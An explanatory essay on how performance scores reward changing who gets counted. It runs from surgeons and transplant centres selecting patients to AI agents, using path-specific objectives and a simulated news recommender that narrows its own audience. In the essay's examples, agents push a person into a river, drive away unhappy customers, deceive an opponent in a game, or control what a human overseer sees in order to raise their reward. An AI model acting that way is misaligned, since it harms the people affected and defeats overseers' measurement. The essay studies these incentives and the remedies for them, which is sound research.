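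The average illness of heart-attack patients did not fall, which suggests that this change did not happen because older people in the two states were becoming healthier. Hospitals have little chance to select heart-attack patients, who usually stay at the hospital that first receives them. The results also held when Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states for comparison, although some estimates became less certain.

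In one survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said that the published figures had led them to accept only healthier candidates, but other surveys found little effect on decisions. Records of heart-attack patients show that the share who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, and that all of the increase came from healthier patients. The rate for sicker patients barely changed in the main comparison, although it fell by about 1 point in the comparison with nearby states. So at least in this group, much of the shift toward healthier patients came from adding healthy patients, as the support agent did when it recruited satisfied customers, rather than from turning sicker ones away.

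Some of the movement between hospitals was probably good for patients. The severity of illness among bypass patients stayed about the same at teaching hospitals but fell sharply elsewhere, which suggests that more of the difficult cases were going to hospitals better equipped for them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the policy did harm overall in the short run. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. Deaths in this group rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

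Earlier studies by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) were much more favourable, finding large improvements in New York's surgical results. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies looked only at patients who had the operation. If surgeons operate on fewer severely ill patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more of the people who needed surgery die.

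Better predictions would reduce the problem but might not end it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that the gap between good and bad surgeons may be widest for the sickest patients, in which case a bad surgeon can hide a lack of skill by treating healthy ones. A cautious surgeon may also avoid risky patients even when the adjustment is right on average, because a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking, while an equally lucky year doesn't bring a matching reward.

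### Transplant waiting lists

A transplant centre chooses its patients when it puts them on the waiting list and again when it decides whether to keep them there. In 2007, new federal rules required public assessments of American transplant centres and audits based on the results. A patient whom a centre had removed from the list could not count against its results for survival after transplant.

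Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues (2016), in *Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity*, followed 90,765 people waiting for a liver at 102 centres between 2002 and 2012. When the rules came in, removals of patients judged too sick for a transplant jumped by 16 percent, and the likelihood of removal then rose by 3 percent each quarter. Patients' characteristics stayed broadly similar. Because the rules covered the whole country, the study had no unaffected centres for comparison, and the main evidence that the rules caused the increase is the timing of the jump.

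Deaths in the year after a transplant did not change significantly. If centres were removing patients who would have done badly, those deaths should have fallen, other things being equal. Perhaps the removed patients would have survived about as well as the rest, or perhaps something else raised deaths. In KFF Health News' *Study Suggests Federal Standard May Be Thwarting Some Transplant Patients*, the liver specialist David Goldberg suggested, more sympathetically, that centres may have been trying to choose the best candidates. Dolgin noted that doctors have no common definition of "too sick to transplant", which makes it hard to tell from the records whether centres were protecting their scores or choosing the best candidates.

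Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2016), in *Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates Are Significantly Associated with Transplant Center*, studied 315,796 kidney transplant candidates between 2007 and 2014, when 29 percent of centres received at least one low performance rating. Those centres removed 68 patients per 1,000 patient-years from the waiting list as too sick or for "other" reasons, against 45 at other centres. Their removal rate was 59 percent higher after adjusting for patients' risk. Removals at the low-rated centres rose by about 29 per 1,000 patient-years after they received the rating.

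The patients these centres removed from their lists were less likely to die afterwards than those removed elsewhere, which suggests they were healthier. This is consistent with the centres trying to protect their next rating. But the low-rated centres were also performing fewer transplants, so they may have shortened their lists simply because they could treat fewer people.

In December 2021, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network approved new measures that included deaths before transplant. Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024) explains that centres were previously not responsible for deaths more than 60 days after a patient left the list. The new measure counts most deaths within a two-year window. The main exceptions are for patients who receive a transplant, transfer to another centre or recover, though deaths among those who recover still count for up to 60 days.

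The measure compares the observed deaths $O$ with the expected deaths $E$:

$$\frac{O+2}{E+2}.$$

According to SRTR's *for transplant center professionals*, reviewers have used the new measure since summer 2024 to identify centres with a ratio above 1.75. A centre with two expected deaths and six actual ones has a ratio of (6 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 2, which is high enough for a review. If two of the six patients died more than 60 days after removal from the waiting list, the old method would leave them out, and the ratio would be only 1.5 with the same expected deaths. The new measure therefore takes away most of what a centre could gain on this score by removing a patient who is close to death. Removal still keeps a patient out of the separate score for survival after transplant. Dolgin, Schold and their colleagues studied removals using data from before the change, so their results cannot show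 whether it has worked.

A transplant centre can also avoid being scored on a patient by never putting them on the waiting list. *Failure to Account for Critical Candidate Characteristics Significantly Biases Kidney Transplant Center* (Kayler and Schold, 2015) found that an earlier measure of how quickly centres transplanted their patients did not properly adjust for several characteristics that affect waiting time. Centres that treated more obese, diabetic, minority or non-privately insured patients were more likely to look bad, and could improve their results by listing fewer of these patients. The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* recommends judging centres on how they serve everyone they list, with nationally agreed criteria for who qualifies. Common criteria would give each centre less control over whom it is scored on, provided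 that someone checks which patients it turns away.

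## An agent that gains when a person is out of its way

The new transplant measure leaves a centre little to gain by removing a dying patient from its list. A *path-specific objective* similarly leaves a software agent little to gain by changing who belongs to the group it is scored on. It scores the agent's actions as if membership had followed a default course, regardless of how the agent affected it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced the method and illustrated it with an agent that can earn more by pushing somebody into a river.

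### The person on the short path

The agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent goes the long way, the ice cream melts first and the reward is only 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, and the task ends | reward 1, and the task ends |
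| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push | person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent goes the long way and earns 1. Its objective evaluates every plan as though the person will stay where they are now. If they are on the path, the short way is worth nothing in that evaluation even if the agent pushes them off, so it has no incentive to push.

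Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents by a reward that represents what the designer cares about and deducts 11 for a push. The ordinary agent gets −1 on this reward, and the path-specific agent still gets 1. The path-specific agent's low score on the original reward is therefore not a defect, because that reward left out the harm to the person.

In another version, the agent has a 10 percent chance of taking a random action at each step, so it occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. At the next step, the evaluation holds the person there, so the agent takes the short way. This agent averages 1.43 on the original reward and 0.9 after the deduction for pushes, which implies an accidental push in about one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this flexibility is often desirable. Going the long way after the accident would not help the person, and the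 ice cream would melt.

### Delicate state

In this example, the designer could deduct 11 for a push. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody can write down a suitable deduction. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle* (hard to specify a reward for) and *manipulable* (easily harmed by deliberate influence). A person's political beliefs are one of their examples.

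A state might be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, or designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. The agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for influencing the state, as with the market price of an asset. Or designers may leave the state out on purpose to keep roles separate, as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

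Membership can be subtle for some of the same reasons. A school would struggle to say which mix of pupils is best, and many people would object if it tried. But Farquhar and colleagues do not apply the idea to membership. In their simulated news recommender, they treat users' loyalty as an ordinary part of the state because they see nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service. Treating membership as delicate extends their work, although the mathematics is the same whatever the variable represents.

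Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is *stable*. A state is stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places, but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove stability, though a single example can disprove it. Some groups are probably more stable than others. Pupils seldom change schools over a minor annoyance, whereas people may cancel an app over one.

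### Crediting an action for only some of its effects

The method separates causal paths in a way that *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains with a medical example. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, it needs the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A trial that gave everyone the same dose of aspirin would not measure this, because some patients take aspirin for other reasons and would continue to do so.

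Pearl calls the effect at a set dose *controlled* and the effect at the dose each patient would have taken without treatment *natural*. For a group, a controlled comparison would set the list of members directly, while a natural comparison uses the members the group would have had if the agent had acted differently, so people who would have left anyway still leave.

The *path-specific effect* extends this to any choice of causal paths. The analyst chooses a reference action $\bar a$ and the arrows to keep. Every variable keeps its usual function, but any input along a deleted arrow takes the value it would have had under $\bar a$. The path-specific effect of an action $a$ is the change in the outcome of this altered model when the agent chooses $a$ instead of $\bar a$. If the analyst keeps every arrow, the path-specific effect equals the total effect.

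A path-specific objective makes this effect on utility the quantity that the agent maximises. The designer has to supply the arrows to keep and the reference action, which Farquhar and colleagues call the *default action*. If the agent will make further decisions, the calculation also needs a policy for them, and they use the one the agent currently expects to follow. This leaves one decision to evaluate at a time. With membership $M$ as the delicate variable, and the later policy left out of the notation, the objective for action $a$ is

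$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,M_{\bar a}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\bar a}\right].$$

The first term is a nested counterfactual in which the agent takes action $a$ but membership is what it would have been under the default. The second term is the same for every $a$, so it does not affect which action is best.

### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues prove their result for a general decision problem in which the state of the world has a delicate part and a robust part. At each step the agent's action can affect both parts, each part can affect the other, and both can affect the reward.

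The proof deletes all arrows from actions and from the robust state to the delicate state, from the present step onwards. Only earlier values of the delicate state can then affect later ones, and the agent's present action comes too late to change the current value. No directed path therefore leads from the action to the delicate state. By the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues, this means the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state in the altered graph.

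But the agent acts in the real world, where those arrows still exist, so the other half of the proof connects the real world to the altered model. In the altered model, every function that takes the delicate state as an input receives the value that state would have under the default action. By definition, the path-specific effect in the original model equals the total effect in the altered one. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real world therefore chooses the action that maximises ordinary utility in the altered model. An incentive is a property of the model in which the agent's policy is optimal, so whether the agent has one depends on the altered graph, which contains no incentive.

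The result applies to an agent that optimises this objective, which trained systems may not do exactly. *MONA* similarly warns that its own method of removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent, because a model with a "character" of its own may pursue reward hacks that training never encouraged.

### Three ways to fill in the blocked variable

To compute the objective, the designer needs a value for what the delicate state would have been. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one.

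- *A default policy.* The designer simulates how the state would develop if a trusted policy made the decisions. They consider this the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
- *A rule for how the state usually evolves.* A company might know that a tenth of its customers leave in a typical month, and apply that rate without simulating the reasons.
- *The current value.* The designer records the state at the time of the decision and holds it there, which is reasonable if little would have changed. The ice-cream agent works this way.

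The choice can change the score. Suppose that one of the eight happy customers in the software company example is about to move abroad and will cancel whatever the agent does. A simulation of "do nothing" that includes the move leaves nine customers averaging 0.69. The ten customers on today's list average 0.70. A rule that removes one customer at random also gives 0.70 on average, because it is equally likely to remove any of the ten.

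Whichever method the designer uses, the filled-in value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the company took its list from the customers who remained at the end of the month, the incentive would return in full. The value also must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual convergence guarantees would then no longer hold.

An earlier fix by Everitt and colleagues is a special case of holding the current value. They proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing those preferences would not increase its reward. They pointed out that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the influence of earlier posts. One way is to train the model to predict the clicks each post would get if it were the only post shown.

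### The ten customers again

In the software company example, eight customers have a satisfaction of 0.8 and two have 0.3. Let the default action be "do nothing", under which all ten stay and nobody joins.

| Action | Ordinary average | Average with membership held at "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Help | 0.75 | **0.75** |
| Discourage | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| Recruit | 0.78 | 0.70 |

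If the agent discourages the two unhappy customers, they still leave but continue to count at 0.3. If it recruits five new customers, they join but don't count. Helping is now the best action and still earns 0.75.

The same repair works for two of the other scores the company considered. With membership held at the original ten, helping gives the highest total, 7.5, and the highest minimum, 0.35. The repair doesn't make helping the best action when the score is the share of customers above 0.5. That share is 80 percent under all four actions, because helping lifts the two unhappy customers only to 0.35, so an agent scored on it has no reason to discourage anyone or to prefer helping.

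Ties like this are a weakness of the method. If the agent could only do nothing or discourage, both would score 0.70, and any small advantage could decide between them. For example, if the company also deducted a little for time spent on each customer's questions, and sending a link to the rival took less time than answering, the agent would send the link.

### Why annoying people must not pay either

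The agent could also get rid of the two unhappy customers by answering them so badly that their satisfaction falls to 0.1 and they leave. The remaining eight would average 0.80, the same as after discouraging the two.

If the designer deletes only the arrow from the agent's decision to membership, discouraging customers scores 0.70, because it affects membership through that arrow. But bad answers still make the two customers leave, because they lower satisfaction and the arrow from satisfaction to membership remains. Bad answers then score 0.80, and annoying people becomes the agent's best action. If the designer deletes both arrows, the two customers stay in the calculation at 0.1 each, and bad answers score (6.4 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.66, the lowest of all. This is why the proof deletes the arrows from the robust state as well as those from the action.

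Membership can also affect satisfaction. Suppose that once the two unhappy customers have gone, the other eight get faster answers and their satisfaction rises to 0.82. If the company kept the original list of names, used the measured satisfaction of those who stayed and filled in 0.3 for each customer who left, the score would be (8 × 0.82 + 2 × 0.3) / 10, or about 0.72, so discouraging would again score more than doing nothing.

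The formal definition avoids this because the altered model uses the baseline membership wherever membership is an input, including in the function for satisfaction. It counts the eight customers at 0.80, as if they still shared the agent's attention with the other two. When members affect one another, the designer therefore has to keep a fixed list of names and also work out how satisfied the remaining members would have been if nobody had left.

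### When the lost member is an accident

The ice-cream agent takes advantage of an accidental push. Suppose the support agent sends a faulty message and one of the two unhappy customers cancels because of it. If the company uses the current membership as the baseline at each new decision, the next baseline has nine customers, who average 0.74. The agent had no incentive to send the message, but the message raised its score, and the agent has no incentive to win the customer back.

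This may be acceptable if the customer is happy with another product. It is much harder to accept if the person still needs what the group provides, like a pupil who has dropped out of school or a patient who has lost a place on a waiting list. The person in the river may also need rescuing, and the ice-cream agent gets no reward for doing that.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem with methods that penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline they compare against restarts at every step, it includes the broken vase once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline runs from the start of the task, when the door was shut, it includes an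 intact vase, so the agent closes the door.

A company could likewise use the membership at the start of the month as its baseline for the whole month. The customer who cancelled would then still count at 0.3, so the agent would have a reason to help them where it could, for instance by moving their data to the new provider. It would still gain nothing by persuading them to return, because the objective gives no credit for changes in membership.

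The designer can also reward accidents unintentionally. On the original reward, the ice-cream agent that sometimes slips averages 1.43, while the careful one gets 1. A company that trained several agents on a path-specific objective, but chose between them by their original reward, could select the one most prone to accidents.

### No credit for keeping or attracting members

Most companies would want their agent to recruit the five satisfied customers, but the repaired score gives it no reason to. The score also gives no credit for keeping customers. If one of the happy customers were about to cancel and a phone call would change her mind, she would be missing from the baseline whether or not the agent called. The call would raise the score only if it also made the other customers more satisfied.

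Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, show how much an agent can lose in this way. In their first game, a player is strong nine times out of ten and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Always defending makes the player look strong even when it is weak, and earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for honest play. When the researchers deleted the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's decision, the player learned to play honestly.

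In the second game, one player knows a hidden number and signals to another, who bets on the number. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. All its earnings depend on influencing the other player. With that causal path removed, every signal was equally good, and the signaller learned nothing. A support agent whose whole job was to win back lapsed customers would be in the same position.

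Sahbane and colleagues did better with *shielding*. Their shield started from a policy known to be honest and replaced it only with better policies that passed a test for deception. It found the best honest policy in both games. But the games last a single step, the other player never adapts, and the test checks every possible situation, which would quickly become impractical in larger problems. A shield for membership would also need a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable ways of gaining and losing people, and the difficulty of writing one is much of what makes membership subtle.

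A more detailed causal diagram might preserve some of the credit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a human overseer who intervenes less and less, which may be because the overseer accurately sees that the agent behaves well or because the agent controls what the overseer sees. Both routes pass through the overseer's information, so the path criterion flags both, and only an analysis of the separate paths can distinguish them. Similarly, a company could use separate variables for customers who stay because they like the service and customers who stay because they can't find the cancel button. It could then block only the path through the second variable, but it would need to know why each person stayed.

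*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* similarly objects that an agent scored by the preferences people would have had without it gets no credit for helping them improve on those preferences. The paper adds that such an agent may still change people for the worse. In its example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but has done nothing about it. An assistant scored by his existing ambition pushes him into poetry, and he ends up unhappy with the life he once wanted.

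The equivalent for membership is an action that pleases the baseline group but drives some of its members away, such as the software company's upgrade, which prices out one happy customer. The upgrade scores slightly higher when membership is held at all ten customers than under the ordinary average, so the path-specific agent has even more reason to launch it. Carey calls any incentivised influence on a variable, including a side effect, an *impact incentive*. The upgrade shows that a path-specific objective can remove the instrumental control incentive on membership and still leave an impact incentive.

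### How this differs from a penalty

The company could instead keep the ordinary average and penalise the agent for changing the group. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write penalties of this kind as

$$r - \beta\, d(s, s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the current state $s$ is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the ten customers, let $d$ be the number of people who have joined or left since the start of the month. Discouraging then scores $0.80 - 2\beta$ and recruiting about $0.78 - 5\beta$, so helping comes first once $\beta$ exceeds 0.025.

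A penalised agent has an incentive to prevent changes, including those it did not cause. Suppose one of the unhappy customers decides on his own to leave. The other nine average 0.74, so if $\beta$ is above about 0.044, the agent does better by stopping him, perhaps by making the cancellation form hard to find. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant. The agent only has to reach a certain square, but a penalty for irreversible changes from the starting state leads it to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

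Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But the comparison can create another incentive, to undo the agent's own work. In a second simulation, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had done nothing. The weight is also hard to set. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that where actions have many unpredictable consequences, any weight that isn't small can make an agent do nothing, but a small one may let it cause harm.

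A path-specific objective has no weight to set, and it gives the agent no reason to stop the unhappy customer from cancelling. If he would have left under the default, the baseline excludes him whether or not the agent stops him, and if the company uses the current list instead, he counts either way. But a penalty can prevent side effects that a path-specific objective allows. With a penalty, the upgrade scores about $0.79 - \beta$, compared with 0.70 for doing nothing, so a weight above about 0.09 would stop the agent from pricing out its happy customer. If the penalty is measured from the starting list, that weight would also make the agent obstruct the unhappy customer who wants to leave.

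## A simulated news recommender that changes its own audience

In the examples so far, the agent could work out how each action would change the group. Many real systems learn only to predict the next click, and how they could benefit from changing their audience is less obvious. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a news site to find out when this happens. The recommender is scored on how well it predicts what visitors will click. It can raise that score by getting better at prediction or by shifting its audience toward visitors whose clicks are easier to predict.

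*Auto-induced distributional shift* is any change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. On a news site, it can be a change in what users like. For example, people who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, and so may click on more stories like it. It can also be a change in membership, meaning who the users are, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Neither kind is bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing some of them, as intended. The news site's designers, however, wanted accuracy to rise through better predictions about the users they already had.

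### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

The software company with ten customers gets a higher score when unhappy customers leave, so there is an incentive to drive them away. If the company trains its agent only on the rating of each conversation, this incentive stays hidden, because customers cancel days later and the training never connects a cancellation with anything the agent wrote. Now suppose the company trains several agents this way, each with its own customers, and every month keeps the agent whose remaining customers are happiest on average.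 It may well keep one that happens to lose unhappy customers. The monthly choice reveals the incentive, even though each agent is trained the same way as before.

A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that has been revealed to it, perhaps because departures are too hard to predict or because another strategy raises the score more. An experiment in which a large recommender does not change its audience is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden.

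The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show which incentives are present. Krueger and colleagues note that designers often hide incentives instead of removing them. For instance, a model would score higher if it learned the answers to its test, so engineers keep the test out of the training data. The incentive stays hidden until someone changes whatever hides it, and engineers may not know what that is.

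### How choosing the best learner reveals an incentive

*Population-based training*, a common way to improve training, runs many learners side by side. Each learns as usual for a fixed number of steps, called the interval. The procedure then ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It usually also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies everything a learner has learned, many times in one run, it can favour particular behaviour as well as good settings.

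To see whether this reveals incentives, Krueger and colleagues built tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and earns the following rewards.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more reward at the current step, whatever the previous move was. The learner trains only on its immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, which is what the designers want here. Cooperating represents giving up some of the current score for a better position at the next step, as a recommender would if it showed an article that few people click but that changes who comes back.

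A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Training still favors defecting because it compares two moves by the same learner at the same moment, and defecting scores higher. Population-based training compares whole learners, so it copies the cooperator, which earns more.

Learners trained without this selection almost never cooperated. Learners trained with it often did, especially in large populations with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it. The same pattern appeared in a test where the learner predicts two random numbers, each zero on average. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict at the next step.

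Part of the explanation is that selection operates over a longer time horizon than the learner does. But selection revealed the incentive even when the interval was a single step, so that its horizon was no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperators tend to have higher scores at any given moment.

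They checked this without selection, using a simple Q-learner that ignored future rewards. It kept an average of the reward it had received after each move and chose the move with the higher average, except for a tenth of the time, when it moved at random. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the program would defect. But it usually repeats its last move, so it mostly records −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of five runs, the two averages stayed close together and the program cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

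In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, ten failed in this way. The failures depended on a hand-set start that gave the program an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and counted its previous move as cooperation. Without that start, the program always learned to defect. The test therefore shows that correlation alone can reveal an incentive, but the failure rate means little outside this game.

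*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small artificial policy was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward that depended on the quality of an action but not on a separate trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. A recommender might likewise acquire a tendency that narrows its audience, even if it receives no feedback about who has left.

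### Twenty recommenders and their audiences

The simulated news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $k$ has a loyalty $g_k$, which fixes how likely it is to be the next visitor:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

The recommender sees the visitor's type and puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the visitor clicks on something. The visitor's loyalty then changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article, so a well-chosen article brings that type back more often. Their interest in that kind of article also rises by 0.003, and the program then rescales their interests to keep the overall size the same.

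Small gains in a type's loyalty add up quickly, because each one makes it more likely that the next visitor will be of that type. Suppose all ten types start with a loyalty of zero, so each makes up a tenth of the visits. If one type's loyalty rises to 3 and the others stay the same, that type makes up 69 percent of the visits. This rise takes at least a hundred visits, because a single visit adds at most 0.03.

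Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time. Each learner was a small neural network with its own copy of the site, and all of them started with the same users. In one condition, the learners trained only on clicks. In the other, they also went through population-based training, which compared their accuracy every ten steps and copied the best ones. Each condition had 20 trials, with matching random seeds.

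With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the audience changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically collapsed to a single user type within a few hundred steps. Collapse doesn't require selection, because the simulation brings back users who like what they see, whatever the recommender is optimizing for. The simulation therefore fixes the direction of the change, and the experiment tests whether selection speeds it up.

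The faster change under selection has two possible causes. Selection may have favoured recommenders that shift their audience, or it may have produced good recommenders sooner, and good recommendations raise loyalty. To tell which, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, selection was associated with less change in the audience than ordinary training was. Above 60 percent, it was associated with more change in both the audience and users' interests. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

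Comparing recommenders with the same accuracy is only a partial control. A narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the change in audience. Two recommenders may have reached the same accuracy in different ways and at different times. The prisoner's dilemma gives clearer evidence that selection reveals hidden incentives, while the simulated news site makes it plausible that group membership could be among the things affected. The main results also held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

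### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, learner $i$ spends step $t$ in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$, so every learner moves to the next copy after each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. Selection compares learners with one another, so it no longer favours the one that made the sacrifice.

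This worked well in the small tests. Cooperation fell nearly to the level of learners without selection, and the Q-learner passed in all 30 runs. The exception was small populations combined with short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

On the news site, swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. Copies of the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the last move, whereas copies of the news site start with the same users but then diverge. A recommender therefore soon faces an audience that another recommender has shaped, and different articles may be best for that audience.

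Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to swapping being only a limited form of baseline, in which a learner is scored against surroundings it didn't influence. With 20 copies, each learner returns to its first one after 20 steps, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The other copies also keep developing on their own, whereas a proper baseline would restart from the current situation at each decision. If the software company rotated its agents among groups of customers, it would have both problems. An agent would eventually return to a group from which it had removed the critics, and until then it would work with groups that no longer resembled its own.

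### The rerun with path-specific objectives

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues ran the news site again with path-specific objectives, which score an action as if the protected variable had followed a default course. They protected users' interests. Each recommender still learned from the clicks it actually received, and only the score used to select among recommenders changed. That score asked how well the recommendations would have done if users' interests had followed a baseline, which they defined in three ways:

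- interests stay as they were at the start;
- interests develop as they would have under random recommendations;
- each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

The experiment used 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations at each step to save time. With all three baselines, users' interests had changed less by the end of training than with ordinary selection. The baseline that simulated random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, and computing the new score added less than 15 percent to training time.

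Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed the recommenders' learning, and inaccurate recommendations change interests less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more than before. A test that stopped early would have favoured context swapping because of the slower learning.

Users' interests changed somewhat under every method, even when recommendations were random, because users in this simulation always come to like whatever they see. Their interests are therefore not stable in the sense used earlier.

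The rerun doesn't test whether a path-specific objective removes an incentive to change the audience. Farquhar and colleagues did not object to building loyalty, so they left it unprotected, and, as they intended, it changed about as much as it had under ordinary selection. But loyalty determines who visits the site, and the score still counted the visitors whom the recommender's own choices had brought back.

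Their view of loyalty is common in the industry, where retention is often the goal. For example, because many matching platforms depend on subscriptions, *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) proposes that they choose recommendations to maximise the chance that users stay. Loyalty is harder to treat as harmless on the news site, because its accuracy score can rise when people leave, whereas a retention score falls.

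### Holding the audience fixed instead

To test the membership incentive, the designer would protect loyalty. Under the update rule, loyalty depends on the previous loyalty, the current visitor, that visitor's interests and the recommendation. In the redrawn diagram, an X marks an arrow to cut.

```
loyalty now         ----->  visitor now     ----->  click now
interests now       ----->  click now
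recommendation now  ----->  click now

recommendation now  --X-->  loyalty next
interests now       --X-->  loyalty next
visitor now         --X-->  loyalty next

loyalty now         ----->  loyalty next    ----->  visitor next  ----->  click next
recommendation now  ----->  interests next  ----->  click next
```

The designer makes the same cuts at every later step. The designer must cut the arrow from recommendation to loyalty because a poorly chosen article can directly put off a type of user, and the arrow from interests because a recommender could change someone's interests now and so affect their loyalty later. The designer also cuts the arrow from the visitor, following the general proof by Farquhar and colleagues, but on this site the other two cuts would be enough, since a recommendation can affect later visitors only through loyalty. In the 2022 version, loyalty rises after a click,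 so the designer would also have to cut an arrow from click to loyalty.

The new score would measure each recommender's accuracy on a baseline audience. Suppose one recommender predicts one user type correctly 90 percent of the time and the other nine types 40 percent of the time, and its favoured type now makes up 69 percent of its visits. Its ordinary accuracy is about 75 percent. A rival that is right 60 percent of the time for every type scores 60 percent, so selection based on ordinary accuracy copies the first recommender. If the ten types count equally, as they roughly did at the start, the first recommender scores 45 percent and selection copies the rival.

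Reweighting the types in this way is an approximation. A type's interests change when it visits, so the full calculation would also simulate how interests would have developed with the baseline audience. If the audience under random recommendations also narrows to a few types, using it as the baseline would bring back much of the problem. Using the starting audience avoids this but ignores turnover that would have happened anyway.

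The experiment would need at least four groups of recommenders, because audiences change on this site for several reasons.

| Recommenders | Likely sources of change in the audience |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | the rules of the simulation |
| Trained on clicks, no selection | the same, plus the effect of good recommendations |
| Selected on ordinary accuracy | the same, plus the revealed incentive |
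| Selected on accuracy for the baseline audience | ideally, no more than without selection |

Krueger and colleagues measured change in the audience with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If an audience of ten equal types became a single type, the divergence of the new audience from the old one would be about 2.3. If one type made up 69 percent of visits and the other nine split the rest equally, it would be about 1.0. The difference in divergence between the last two groups, at similar accuracy on the baseline audience, would be an estimate of how much of the change comes from the incentive.

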